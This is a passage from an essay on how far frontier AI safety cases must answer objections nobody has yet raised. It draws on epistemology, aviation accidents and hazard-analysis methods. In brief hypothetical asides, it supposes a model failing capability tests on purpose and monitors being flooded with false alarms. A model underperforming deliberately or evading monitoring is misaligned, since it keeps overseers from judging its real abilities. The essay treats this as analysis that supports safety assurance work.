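Ballantyne makes a related argument about *unpossessed evidence*, which people have reason to think exists but have not examined. The philosopher Joe Milburn illustrates it with Pat, who reads the psychologist B. F. Skinner and becomes convinced of behaviorism. She then hears that Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's view and persuaded some psychologists and linguists. Pat doesn't know what Chomsky's criticisms were, but it no longer seems reasonable for her to hold her belief as before.

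A company's board would be in Pat's position if it learned that outside testers had written a critical report on the safety case and that some of the company's engineers found it convincing. The board should be less confident in the safety case even before it reads the report. But the testers have already raised their objection, so the example shows only that assessors should take account of objections that others have raised but they haven't read. An example of an unraised objection would need evidence from which no one has yet drawn an objection. Unexamined monitoring logs would be such evidence if the logs of similar models had usually contained surprises.

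Milburn replies that Ballantyne's arguments do not threaten the rationality of our beliefs, even controversial ones, although he agrees that unpossessed evidence is a problem. A board can largely avoid this dispute, because it can read the report and have someone examine the logs before it decides. The dispute matters more when the board cannot get the evidence, for instance because an intelligence agency has classified it.

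### What earlier scientists failed to think of

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) concerns ideas that nobody had, whereas the arguments so far concern critics and evidence that were available in principle. Stanford, a philosopher of science, points out that when scientists accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, their method is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious rivals, and he argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so.

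Stanford's main examples come from theories of inheritance. Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the corresponding parts of the child. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material. August Weismann later did think of hereditary material passing down the generations, but he assumed that it must divide up as cells specialize. He overlooked the possibility that each cell keeps all of it and uses only a part. The evidence of the time fitted the ideas Darwin and Weismann missed well enough, and later scientists accepted them.

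For a safety case, Stanford's argument might run:

1. The case concludes that a system is safe because its authors have ruled out every serious way in which it could be unsafe.
2. Capable people who reasoned by elimination in the past often overlooked serious possibilities.
3. The authors have no special ability that those people lacked.
4. They have therefore probably overlooked some too.

In an inability argument, evaluators attribute a model's failure on test tasks to a lack of ability after ruling out bad prompts, too little time and any other explanations they can think of. The model may have failed for a reason they haven't thought of.

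Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger offer the best formal reply in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Some physicists trust string theory, despite its lack of direct experimental support, partly because a long search has produced no good alternative. Dawid and colleagues prove that such a failure can raise the probability of a theory. Let *H* be the hypothesis, *Y* the number of alternatives that fit the evidence equally well, and *F* the fact that a search has found none. If *F* bears on *H* only through *Y*, then

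$$P(H \mid F) = \sum_i P(H \mid Y=i)\,P(Y=i \mid F)$$

A failed search makes small values of *Y* more likely, because a search is less likely to find an alternative when there are fewer of them. *H* is also more likely to be true when it has fewer alternatives, so the failed search raises the probability of *H*.

In an invented example, evaluators think it equally likely that the explanation "the model lacks the ability" has no rivals or has three. The explanation is certain to be true if it has no rivals and has a one in four chance if it has three, so its probability is 0.625. The evaluators then search for rivals, using a method that would miss all three half the time, and find none. The probability that there are no rivals rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that the model lacks the ability rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

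But if no one could have imagined the three rivals, the search would have failed in either situation and the probability would stay at 0.625. Dawid and colleagues recognize this difficulty and include a separate variable for how hard the problem is. Their theorem needs some chance that people would have found an alternative if one existed. It is therefore a good answer to someone who says a failed search proves nothing, but a poor answer to Stanford, whose examples are of capable people who did not think of the alternative.

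Stanford's argument has weaknesses when applied to safety rather than science. A scientific theory is undermined if a better one exists, but a safety case can survive many theoretical mistakes if the developer has left enough margin. His examples also come from attempts to explain hidden mechanisms with little evidence. Pigliucci thinks physicists have more right than philosophers to dismiss unknown alternatives, because experiments restrict the range of possible physical theories much more than they restrict philosophical positions. By that measure, Stanford's argument does little to weaken a safety case for an ordinary bridge, but it considerably weakens one for a new kind of AI model.

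### The roof of Flight 243

Surprises still occur in aircraft engineering, even though the field has plenty of data. On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was about 24,000 feet above Hawaii when a large section of its cabin roof tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane, a Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights. Engineers had expected the fuselage's reinforcing straps to confine damage from any cracking to a small area and let the air escape safely. Instead, many tiny fatigue cracks along a joint linked up, and the skin failed all at once.

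The sociologist John Downer uses the accident in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011) to introduce the idea of an *epistemic accident*, which happens because an engineering assumption turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it at the time. His argument applies to any safety case that relies on tests and theory:

1. Engineers must assume that their tests and theories represent the real system in real use.
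2. No finite amount of testing can prove all these assumptions.
3. Some reasonable assumptions will therefore be false, and some of the false ones will cause accidents.

Downer concludes that even perfect diligence wouldn't prevent every accident. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in novel technologies, because engineers learn which of their assumptions are false largely from how the technology performs in use. Frontier AI developers replace their models every few months, so if he is right, they should expect more epistemic accidents than aircraft makers should.

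The best reply is that Flight 243 was less surprising than Downer's category implies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1989) found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the damage. Boeing had known for years that the glue in these joints could fail, and in 1987 it had told airlines to inspect them for fatigue cracks. The Federal Aviation Administration made only some of those inspections mandatory. On this account, a competent search would have found the objection, and people had already stated parts of it.

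Both accounts can be partly right. Better inspections would probably have prevented the accident, but poor inspections do not explain why the roof came off a fuselage that engineers had designed to release pressure through a small opening. The relevant warnings are also easy to pick out in hindsight. Flight 243 is therefore good evidence that diligent engineers can be wrong about how a system fails, and weaker evidence that nobody could have known.

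### Evidence the developer should have had

If the objection to the 737's joints was foreseeable, a different argument applies. Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), describes a *normative defeater* as a doubt or belief that someone ought to have, given the available evidence, and that indicates one of their beliefs is false or unreliable. Sanford Goldberg developed the idea in *Should Have Known* (2017), arguing that what people ought to know depends partly on what others are entitled to expect of them. For example, patients are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with medical research, so a doctor who skips the journals and prescribes a drug that recent trials have discredited is not excused by not knowing about the trials.

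The argument for safety cases is short:

1. A developer that asks the public to rely on its safety case ought to make a competent search for objections.
2. Such a search would have found a certain defeater.
3. The developer's claim is therefore unjustified, even if the developer has never heard of the defeater.

Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by not looking for objections. The rule is also compatible with the view that people may trust a belief by default until they have grounds for doubt, because the developer ought to have had those grounds.

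An opponent can say that the developer's ignorance is blameworthy but that its belief is still justified by the evidence it has. A common reply appeals to examples that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. In one, a woman reads a true newspaper report of an assassination and does not hear the false denials that everyone around her has heard. Harman thought that she does not know about the assassination, and some epistemologists have inferred that evidence people lack can also destroy their justification. In 2024, Goldberg criticized this reply in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*. He pointed out that Harman regarded his examples as Gettier cases, like the stopped clock, so he would have said that the woman's belief is still justified. Harman's examples therefore don't establish that missing evidence can destroy justification, and that conclusion needs another argument.

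A regulator can decide whether to rely on a safety case without settling how to describe the developer's state of mind, because failure to search competently for objections is a good reason to refuse. A more practical difficulty is defining a competent search. Doctors have journals and professional standards, but frontier AI developers have no agreed standards yet. On Goldberg's account, developers would face few normative defeaters if their industry expected little of them. Regulators can correct this by stating what they expect.

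Normative defeat does not cover unconceived objections, even when expectations about what people should have thought of are strict, because no one can be expected to have had an idea that was unavailable to everyone who could have taken part in the search.

### Which objections each argument supports

| Argument | Unraised objections it supports counting | Result if accepted in full |
|---|---|---|
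| Contingency | All of them, since any objection might have had someone to raise it | General skepticism |
| Missing critics | Those that an available specialist would find, and some that nobody available would | General skepticism if every imaginable critic counts |
| Unpossessed evidence | Foreseeable ones that would come from a known but unexamined source | Doubt about many controversial claims |
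| Unconceived alternatives | Unconceived ones | Doubt about claims reached by elimination in fields with a poor record |
| Epistemic accidents | Unconceived ones | No proof of perfect safety, but high confidence where experience is long |
| Normative defeat | Foreseeable ones | No skepticism |

The contingency argument leads to general skepticism because almost every belief has a possible opponent. If possible opponents counted as much as actual ones, they would undermine a safety case no more than they undermine the belief that the office is open on Monday, and a regulator would have no reason to treat a careful case differently from a careless one. The argument from missing critics also leads to general skepticism unless something like Barnett and Li's test limits which critics count.

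Stanford's and Downer's arguments avoid this result because they rely on a record of mistakes. An assessor cannot specify an objection that no one has thought of, and can say only that "there may be something we have missed." That remark is empty if it means only that people are fallible. It has some weight if similar cases have often failed for reasons that nobody foresaw, but frontier AI has little such record yet.

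## Arguments for answering only objections someone has grounds to raise

A developer who is told that "there may be something we have missed" can fairly ask why anyone thinks so. Some philosophers hold that a doubt needs grounds just as a belief does, and others point out that nobody could finish answering every possible objection. Both arguments support a more lenient standard than Rushby's, but developers would still have to answer more objections than they might hope.

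### Doubts without a reason

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce attacked Descartes's plan of starting philosophy by doubting everything. Peirce argued that people can only pretend to doubt beliefs that it does not occur to them to question, so they finish with the same beliefs they started with. He accepted that someone might later come to doubt one of these beliefs, but for a positive reason. Elsewhere, he called it idle to tell people to doubt a familiar belief without saying something that would make them really doubt it.

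Applied to a safety case, the argument is:

1. A doubt counts against a claim only if someone has a positive reason for it.
2. The bare supposition that a sound objection exists is no reason to doubt this safety case in particular.
3. The developer therefore need not answer it.

This deals fairly well with unspecified objections. It is less useful against foreseeable ones, because Peirce's remark about beliefs that nobody thinks to question also applies to the engineers who trusted the straps in the 737's fuselage. They had no real doubt, but the roof still came off. Peirce also didn't advise people to stop looking for objections. He thought that the author of a theory ought to start doubting it if disciplined and candid people examine it and refuse to accept it. Developers can't make themselves doubt a safety case, but they can give it to people who might doubt it.

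Peirce also thought reasoning should resemble a cable of many thin fibers rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A safety case that follows Rushby's rules is more like a chain, since one false premise can leave the top-level claim without support. If a developer has several independent arguments for safety, an unnoticed flaw in one of them weakens the case less.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made a related point about knowledge in "Other Minds" (1946). Having enough evidence, he wrote in a passage quoted on Oxford University Press's blog, "doesn't mean everything". In his example, someone claims to have seen a goldfinch and gives its red head as her reason. If a critic objects that many other birds have red heads, she has to answer, because the objection identifies a definite gap in her evidence. But as *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* (2022) explains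 his view, she doesn't have to show that the bird isn't stuffed unless she has a special reason to suspect that it is.

Suppose a model fails its hacking tests and the developer concludes that it cannot hack. Someone might object that models also fail when the prompts are bad. This is like the objection that other birds also have red heads, and the developer must answer it even if nobody has shown that these prompts were bad. The objection that the model may have failed on purpose is closer to the objection that the bird may be stuffed. By Austin's rule, anyone who raises it needs a special reason, such as signs that the model has failed other tests on purpose. The objection that something may be wrong with the tests is vaguer than either.

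Austin, however, meant enough evidence "within reason" and for present purposes, and a regulator's purposes differ from a birdwatcher's. A regulator who wrongly approves a dangerous model may have no chance to correct the mistake, unlike a birdwatcher who mistakes a stuffed bird for a live one, so much weaker grounds can justify checking whether the model failed on purpose.

A skeptic may still insist that no one can know a bird is a goldfinch without knowing that it isn't stuffed. A regulator doesn't have to settle that question, because approval requires a low enough risk, not knowledge.

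### Who has to justify what

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), made this attitude to doubt part of a general account of justification, and Michael Williams has defended a similar one. As Heyndels (2019) summarizes it, Brandom wants to avoid a regress in which every justification needs another, so he treats some claims as "innocent until proven guilty". He calls this the "default and challenge structure" of entitlement. A developer could use it as follows:

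1. If people had to justify every claim before relying on it, they could never finish, because each justification would contain further claims.
2. They must therefore have a right to some claims by default, which they keep until someone challenges them.
3. A challenge is also a claim, so the challenger may have to justify it.
4. A developer therefore has a right to its safety claim until someone makes a justified challenge.

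The conclusion follows only if people have a default right to make safety claims. Brandom's examples are "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers", which nearly anyone can check. The claim that a new AI model is safe enough is hard to check, the company making the claim stands to profit from it, and other people would suffer much of the harm if it were false. Under Buhl and colleagues' presumption of unsafety, developers have no default right to make this claim. Safety regulation usually takes the same approach.

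That presumption applies to the top-level claim and doesn't have to extend to every premise below it. A reviewer who checks the seven-day argument can take the addition and the accuracy of the office clocks for granted. If she demanded evidence for those too, the regress in step 1 would begin. She shouldn't take for granted that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, because that premise is as doubtful as the conclusion it supports. So a developer can be entitled by default only to premises that reviewers would accept from anyone.

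Once a developer has supported a doubtful premise with good evidence, it can fairly expect a reviewer who still isn't satisfied to say what is wrong with it. Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion, which falls on the side that loses if the court remains unconvinced, from the burden of producing evidence on a particular point, which can pass back and forth. The developer should keep the burden of persuasion throughout, but the burden of producing evidence can pass to the critic. This is fair only if the critic can see the developer's evidence. An outsider who suspects that the monitoring logs contain attacks the monitor missed cannot produce grounds for the suspicion if the developer withholds the logs.

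### Replies that need replies

A developer who accepts the burden of proof may still ask where the duty to answer objections stops. Ralph Johnson, a Canadian logician, gave the best-known defense of such a duty in *Manifest Rationality* (2000). He holds that a full argument has an "illative core" of premises and a conclusion, and a "dialectical tier" in which the arguer addresses objections and rival positions. *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?* (2010) notes that the tier covers possible objections as well as existing ones. Johnson's reason is that an argument should persuade people rationally, and rational people who know of an objection will wait to hear the answer.

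The philosopher Trudy Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, agreed with the aim but thought that a duty to answer every objection would be unrealistic. She imagined someone who works for years to answer all objections and finishes on November 30, 1997, only for a reader to raise a new one the next day. She therefore distinguished two standards, both of which apply at a particular time:

- An *Exhaustive Case* has a cogent main argument, and its author has answered every objection and every rival position that anyone has put forward so far, either by rebutting it or by amending the argument.
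- A *Good Case* also has a cogent main argument, but its author needs to answer only the significant objections and rival positions.

Govier judges an objection's significance by whether it would defeat the argument if correct and whether the audience takes it seriously. She includes the audience because arguers who judge significance for themselves may favor their own side. That is a sensible precaution for a safety case, though an inexperienced regulator may take the wrong objections seriously. A larger problem is that both standards apply only to objections people have raised, so they favor a developer that keeps its case secret.

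Govier later defined objections more broadly, to include those that a rational person in the intended audience might plausibly raise (quoted in Johnson 1999, *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*). This definition again covers foreseeable objections, so it also brings back the problem of deciding where to stop.

Govier also saw a regress. If every argument needs replies to objections, and each reply is itself an argument, then each reply needs further replies, and so on forever. Some arithmetic shows when this is a real danger. Suppose reviewers raise 20 serious objections, and each reply provokes on average *r* new serious ones. If *r* is below 1, the total number of replies is

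$$20\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{20}{1-r}$$

Suppose a developer starts with 20 objections, and each reply prompts an average of *r* new ones. If *r* is 0.5, the developer can expect to write 40 replies in total. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Unspecified objections keep *r* at 1 or more, because someone can say "there may be something wrong with that" about every reply, including the reply to the last time it was said. The developer can therefore finish if it has to answer only specific and serious objections, but not if it must also answer unspecified ones.

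Johnson tried to limit the duty in a similar way. In the 1999 paper, he separates constructing an argument from revising it. During revision, people should respond to the serious objections they have received. Johnson calls an objection serious if it comes with supporting reasons, makes the argument appear wrong, and concerns a crucial premise. If two people make the same objection, one reply is enough.

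Requiring objectors to give reasons suits a debate between philosophers better than a safety review. If a reviewer asks whether the developer tested the final model or an earlier version, she hasn't given an argument, so by Johnson's rule the developer has no duty to reply. But a developer that declined to answer should not get approval.

Johnson expects people constructing an argument to deal with "The Standard Objections", the ones prominent in discussions of the topic. For an inability argument, these would include bad prompts, too little time and test tasks that do not resemble real work. The list is useful but will be short in a young field. Johnson adds that arguers must answer a serious objection even if only they know about it. He mentions Wittgenstein's criticism of Bertrand Russell's theory of judgment, which Russell said had paralyzed him. An AI company whose engineers privately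 know of a flaw in its tests is in the same position, so it must address the flaw even if no reviewer has raised it.

Johnson's *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (2001) considers arguers who receive more objections than they can handle. He rejects answering none of them, only the easy ones or only the interesting ones. He argues that they should start with reasoned criticism that could defeat the argument. How many objections they must deal with depends on their situation, so a book should deal with more than a conference paper. By the same reasoning, a safety case for a system that could kill thousands of people should deal with more than either.

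These limits still do not settle which unraised objections an arguer must anticipate. Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, proposes that arguers should describe objections accurately, answer them adequately and choose the appropriate ones, but he admits that this choice is "uncharted territory". Part of his reply to the regress is that only the model case of an argument needs a dialectical tier. He concedes in a note that this leaves the regress in place for arguments that do need one. A safety case is surely such an argument.

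Authors may also be bad at anticipating objections. Govier describes interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people what causes school failure, unemployment and relapse into crime. Half could not state an objection to their own view, and one of them said, "I seem to have covered everything." These were ordinary people, not safety engineers, and the graduate students in philosophy did very well, so training may help.

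Jonathan Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, went further and denied that a good argument requires its author to answer objections at all, mainly because such a duty would demand too much and so harm the practice of arguing. He thought that treating argument as a social activity would better achieve the duty's purpose. If safety cases followed this approach, a developer would make its best case and leave the objections to critics.

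Answering only the objections someone has grounds to raise works in scholarship, where rivals read one another's papers and mistakes can usually be corrected later. A safety case may have only a handful of readers, and people may act on it before a critic finds the weak step. Adler also held that arguers may dismiss an objection without explanation if they have good reason to think it fails. In a safety review, the regulator would then be unable to tell whether the reason was good or merely convenient.

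Scott Aikin's *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal* (2018) explains what is wrong with silently dismissing an objection. An expert who knows that the objection is mistaken may still be justified in her belief, but a listener who doesn't know this has a defeater and isn't justified in accepting her conclusion until someone removes that defeater. A board or regulator that relies on a safety case is in the listener's position. One of Aikin's suggestions for handling the regress is that arguers may stop for practical reasons as long as they are willing to resume if new questions come up.

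### When missing objections and missing replies cancel

A developer can also answer an unspecified objection in kind:

1. If a sound objection that nobody has stated may exist, so may a sound reply to it.
2. Nobody knows the content of either, so nobody has reason to expect one more than the other.
3. The two possibilities cancel, and confidence in the case should stay where it is.

Something like this is true of an assessor who has already taken account of everything she knows, including how people searched for objections. If *S* means that the system is safe and *I* stands for whatever information turns up later, probability theory requires that

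$$P(S) = E[P(S \mid I)]$$

A person's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expected further discussion to lower her confidence on average, she should have lowered it already.

Developers often base their stated confidence on the written argument alone, ignoring how people searched for points on each side. Suppose there are 20 sound points on each side. The developer's staff have found 18 in favor of the system, while a few part-time critics have found 8 against it. That leaves 2 points in favor and 12 against still to be found. The second premise is then false, and an assessor who knows how the search went should lower her confidence before anyone finds any of those 12.

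Unequal costs make even a small imbalance important. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *A* the cost of approving an unsafe system and *R* the cost of refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

If wrongly approving a system is as bad as wrongly refusing one, any confidence above 0.5 is enough for approval, and a slight surplus of missing objections will rarely matter. If wrongly approving it is 999 times as bad, approval needs confidence above 0.999, so a surplus that lowered confidence from 0.9995 to 0.9985 would reverse the decision.

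Doubts that look balanced may also fail to cancel out. Suppose a developer's best guess is that its system has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster, which is the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. Suppose also that unstated considerations are equally likely to make the true figure ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of one in a million and one in a hundred million is about five in ten million, or five times the limit, because a tenfold increase adds much more risk than a tenfold decrease removes.

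The symmetry argument succeeds against a critic who says there could be an error but knows nothing else about the case. It fails when the search was lopsided, or when the developer gives a typical figure for the risk and ignores how much worse it could be.

### Hazards that were already on the list

People who worry about unraised objections may also neglect those already raised. Reviewers have limited time, and imagining new hazards leaves them less of it for known ones, which have the advantage that someone can investigate and perhaps fix them. On this view, developers should resolve the objections they already have before looking for more.

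One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that many of the hazards it listed had been left "open" or "unclassified". Asking what had happened to those entries required no unusual imagination.

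The accident shows that an organization can accept a safety case that leaves some of its own listed hazards unresolved, but not that the search for new hazards used up the time. Haddon-Cave blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. That assumption was a kind of default entitlement, and it made the safety case look like paperwork. He also concluded that careful work would have exposed the fire risk, which supports a duty to search competently as much as a duty to resolve the hazards already listed. And one accident cannot show how often listed but neglected hazards cause disasters compared with unlisted ones.

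### Answers for specific objections, a discount for the rest

An intermediate position requires the developer to address every credible, specific objection that reviewers raise or that a competent search would find. The developer can refute the objection, change the system or the argument, or record the objection as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is acceptable. An unspecified objection does not require a response at any particular step of the argument, so nobody can block approval merely by saying that something may be wrong. It affects only the assessors' overall confidence.

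Let *m* be the probability that the authors and reviewers have missed a serious flaw. Then

$$P(\text{safe}) = (1-m)\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{no missed flaw}) + m\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{missed flaw})$$

Suppose the system is 99% likely to be safe if nobody has missed a flaw and 50% likely to be safe if somebody has. If *m*, the probability of a missed flaw, is 10%, the system is 94.1% likely to be safe overall. A developer can raise that figure by searching harder, which lowers *m*, or by adding safety margins, which make a missed flaw less harmful. These numbers are invented, and a real assessor would have to base *m* on the quality of the search and the record of similar systems.

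Recording an objection must involve more than mentioning it. Johnson describes how the philosopher John Searle responded to L. Jonathan Cohen's detailed attack on a doctrine Searle defended. In a footnote to one of his articles, Searle wrote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted" and gave no reasons. A developer could fill a register of residual doubts with entries that dismiss objections in the same way.

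People who favor a strict standard would still object that *m* is a guess, and that if the worst outcome is thousands of deaths, a developer shouldn't be able to make up for an inadequate search by subtracting a few percentage points. People who favor a lenient standard would object that a discount with no specific reason behind it is Peirce's pretended doubt expressed as a number, and that a hostile assessor could make it as large as she liked.

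The two sides would also disagree about what counts as a specific objection. The objection "Monitoring may miss attacks that look like ordinary traffic" describes a mechanism but no actual attack. A strict reviewer would expect the developer to answer it, while a lenient one would first ask the critic to show that such an attack is possible.

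## Methods of searching for unraised objections

Strict and lenient reviewers disagree about which objections a developer must answer, but both expect a competent search for the foreseeable ones. Engineers have several search methods, each better at finding some kinds of objection than others, so the choice of method partly determines which objections a developer will overlook.

### Why authors overlook objections to their own case

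Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because engineers set out to show that the system is safe. She advised them to try to show that it is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar diagnosis. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular one, and a company that wants to release a model has an obvious motive to conclude that it is safe. Without meaning to deceive anyone, its staff might choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the model's hacking ability.

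One method is for the developer's team to argue for safety as strongly as it can while challengers try to find flaws in its argument, like defense and prosecution lawyers in court. The team first attacks its own case, for example with a *pre-mortem*, in which people imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for further faults, followed by outsiders.

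Barrett and colleagues expect the biases of the two sides to cancel out to a substantial degree. That seems optimistic if twenty people write the case and one colleague challenges it part-time. In one encouraging anecdote they give, an external review of a missile defense system uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe.

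Bloomfield and colleagues still prefer cases that argue for safety. They point out that several layers of review should remove undue optimism in a regulated industry, but they also advise developers to generate doubts deliberately. This practice matters more for frontier AI, which has fewer layers of review.

### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers follow Leveson's advice more literally and build the whole argument out of doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, took the idea from Francis Bacon, who thought that scientists should establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. On this view, a successful test means nothing until someone says which doubt it removes. The procedure, now called *eliminative argumentation*, is:

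1. For each claim, look for counterexamples.
2. For each item of evidence, look for reasons it might be invalid.
3. For each inference, look for conditions under which the premises would be true and the conclusion still doubtful.
4. Eliminate each doubt with evidence or argument, or break it into more specific doubts.
5. Stop when no further doubt seems credible.
6. Report how many of the *n* doubts have gone, written *i*|*n* and read "*i* out of *n*".

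Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. The example includes six doubts about this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions of use may have been atypical. The developer has eliminated all but the last two doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

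The list is useful because it shows the developer what to do next, which is to test the keypad with other users in other conditions. The count is much less useful. If the markings wear off after a year and nobody has thought of this, the count is still 4|6. If the developer eliminates the last two doubts, it can report 6|6, which counts as total confidence under this method. A less thorough team that thought of only two doubts could report total confidence sooner, with 2|2. If a colleague then mentions the worn markings, the developer's 6|6 drops to 6|7, even though the search for doubts has improved.

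Nothing in the procedure for eliminative argument ensures that the argument "identifies all sources of doubt", although Goodenough (2015) says in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* that it does. Goodenough and colleagues do include the doubt that the team has missed a relevant design error, but they count it as a single doubt, so it adds 1 to *n* whether the team is likely to have missed nothing or a dozen errors.

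Even the listed doubts are hard to count sensibly. In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) imagines two doubts about a software test. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives 1|2, though hardly anyone would worry about the second. Analysts can also divide the same uncertainty in different ways. In an example Graydon takes from an earlier report by Goodenough's team, incomplete test coverage gives 1|2 or 3|4 depending on which units of the program the analyst counts.

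The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the notation, avoided these problems by treating the numbers only as ranks. He arranged tests in order of importance, with each test including all the earlier ones, and compared only hypotheses of the same kind. In his example, the biologist Karl von Frisch was testing whether bees could find food by its color, so he also varied its shape and smell. Cohen assumed that each field has an established list of such variables, but frontier AI has none. Graydon also knew of no study showing that a plain count of doubts is useful.

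Goodenough and colleagues can reply with their own recommendation, which is to look at the remaining doubts and ignore the denominator. One doubt remains both when one of two has been eliminated (1|2) and when three of four have (3|4). This answers the complaint about dividing doubts well, but it doesn't help with doubts that nobody listed.

Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of a list of possible faults that looks complete but leaves out faults that develop later. A newly installed light is faulty only if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. An electrician who rules out all three has shown that the light works today, but any of the parts could still fail next month.

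### Guide words and control loops

Chemical engineers developed a method in the 1960s that prompts people to ask such questions. In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, analysts go through a diagram of a plant and apply a fixed set of guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) to each part. When they apply "reverse" to the flow in a pipe, they ask whether liquid could run backward, even if nobody has suggested it. They record each plausible deviation with its causes and consequences.

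Leveson's own method is *systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. For every control action, they then ask four questions:

- What harm follows if nobody takes the action?
- What harm follows if somebody does take it?
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

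People can apply the same technique to an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests applying a fixed set of guide words to each claim, assumption and item of evidence in a safety case. The guide words are mainly intended to reveal what the decision-maker fails to understand, but they can also reveal defeaters.

Both methods depend on the diagram. If it omits a cloud company that hosts a second copy of the model, the analysts won't find that copy by applying guide words. The methods also produce many questions. Applying seven guide words to each of 40 elements in a safety case produces 280 questions, most of them pointless, and tired analysts may start answering "not applicable" without thinking.

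### Searching the seven-day argument twice

The table illustrates the differences by listing some doubts that eliminative argumentation and STPA would each probably prompt about the argument that a developer can take its model offline within seven days of a novel attack.

| Step in the argument | Eliminative argumentation | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | Earlier attacks stayed hidden for weeks | Attackers could flood the monitors with false alarms |
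| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | Staff practiced on an attack that was easy to analyze | The model stays online while staff revise a document |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | Executives may ignore the protocol | Attackers keep the code that the model has already written for them |
| Losses over seven days stay below $1 billion | Past attackers had no AI, so their attacks may have spread more slowly | None, because past losses are not part of the control diagram |

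Eliminative argumentation is better at finding weak evidence, since it makes people ask what each record or drill supports, while STPA is better at finding faults that leave every premise true. For example, the developer could detect the attack, revise the case and switch the model off on schedule, and attackers could still use the code they obtained on the second day. *Safe after seven days* was never a premise, but anyone relying on the argument would assume it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises a similar challenge with a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent, where a promise to take the agent offline does not deal with code already in shipped products.

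The question about order also suggests an improvement, which is for the developer to switch the model off first and revise the safety case afterward. That would cost the developer up to five days of revenue each time, including after false alarms, which may be why the argument has the steps in the other order.

A skilled analyst might find any of these doubts with either method, and one short argument is a small test. Neither method would supply the content of an unconceived objection. STPA would make analysts ask what happens if monitoring fails to report an attack, but they would still have to imagine how it could fail. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by Graydon that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The table gives this some support, because the doubts about the shutdown come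 from thinking about the system and its users as well as the text of the argument.

### Checklists

Using a checklist takes less work than either method because someone else has already thought of the questions. Barrett and colleagues wrote one for inability arguments about cyber misuse. Its 19 entries cover faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. For the entry on circularity, for example, a developer checks whether a test's designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability the test is meant to measure. To avoid considering only familiar dangers, the developer might include at least one route to harm that is absent from the literature.

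The entry on consistent terms reveals another problem in the seven-day argument. One premise is that the developer takes the model offline within a day of the safety claim "becoming false". But the claim becomes false when the model first makes a novel attack possible, which may be long before anyone notices. Read literally, the premise requires a shutdown within a day of that moment, which nobody could guarantee and which would make the premises about detection and revision unnecessary. The developer presumably means within a day of *finding out* that the claim is false, which a few more words would make clear.

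Checklists fail when people treat them as a formality. A busy team can easily answer yes to the question "Have you mitigated potential Black Swan Events that could disrupt system safety?" Checklists also mostly help with foreseeable objections, because their entries come from problems that somebody has already imagined. However, a published checklist makes it harder for a developer to claim that it could not have been expected to ask the questions on the list.

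### Language models as critics

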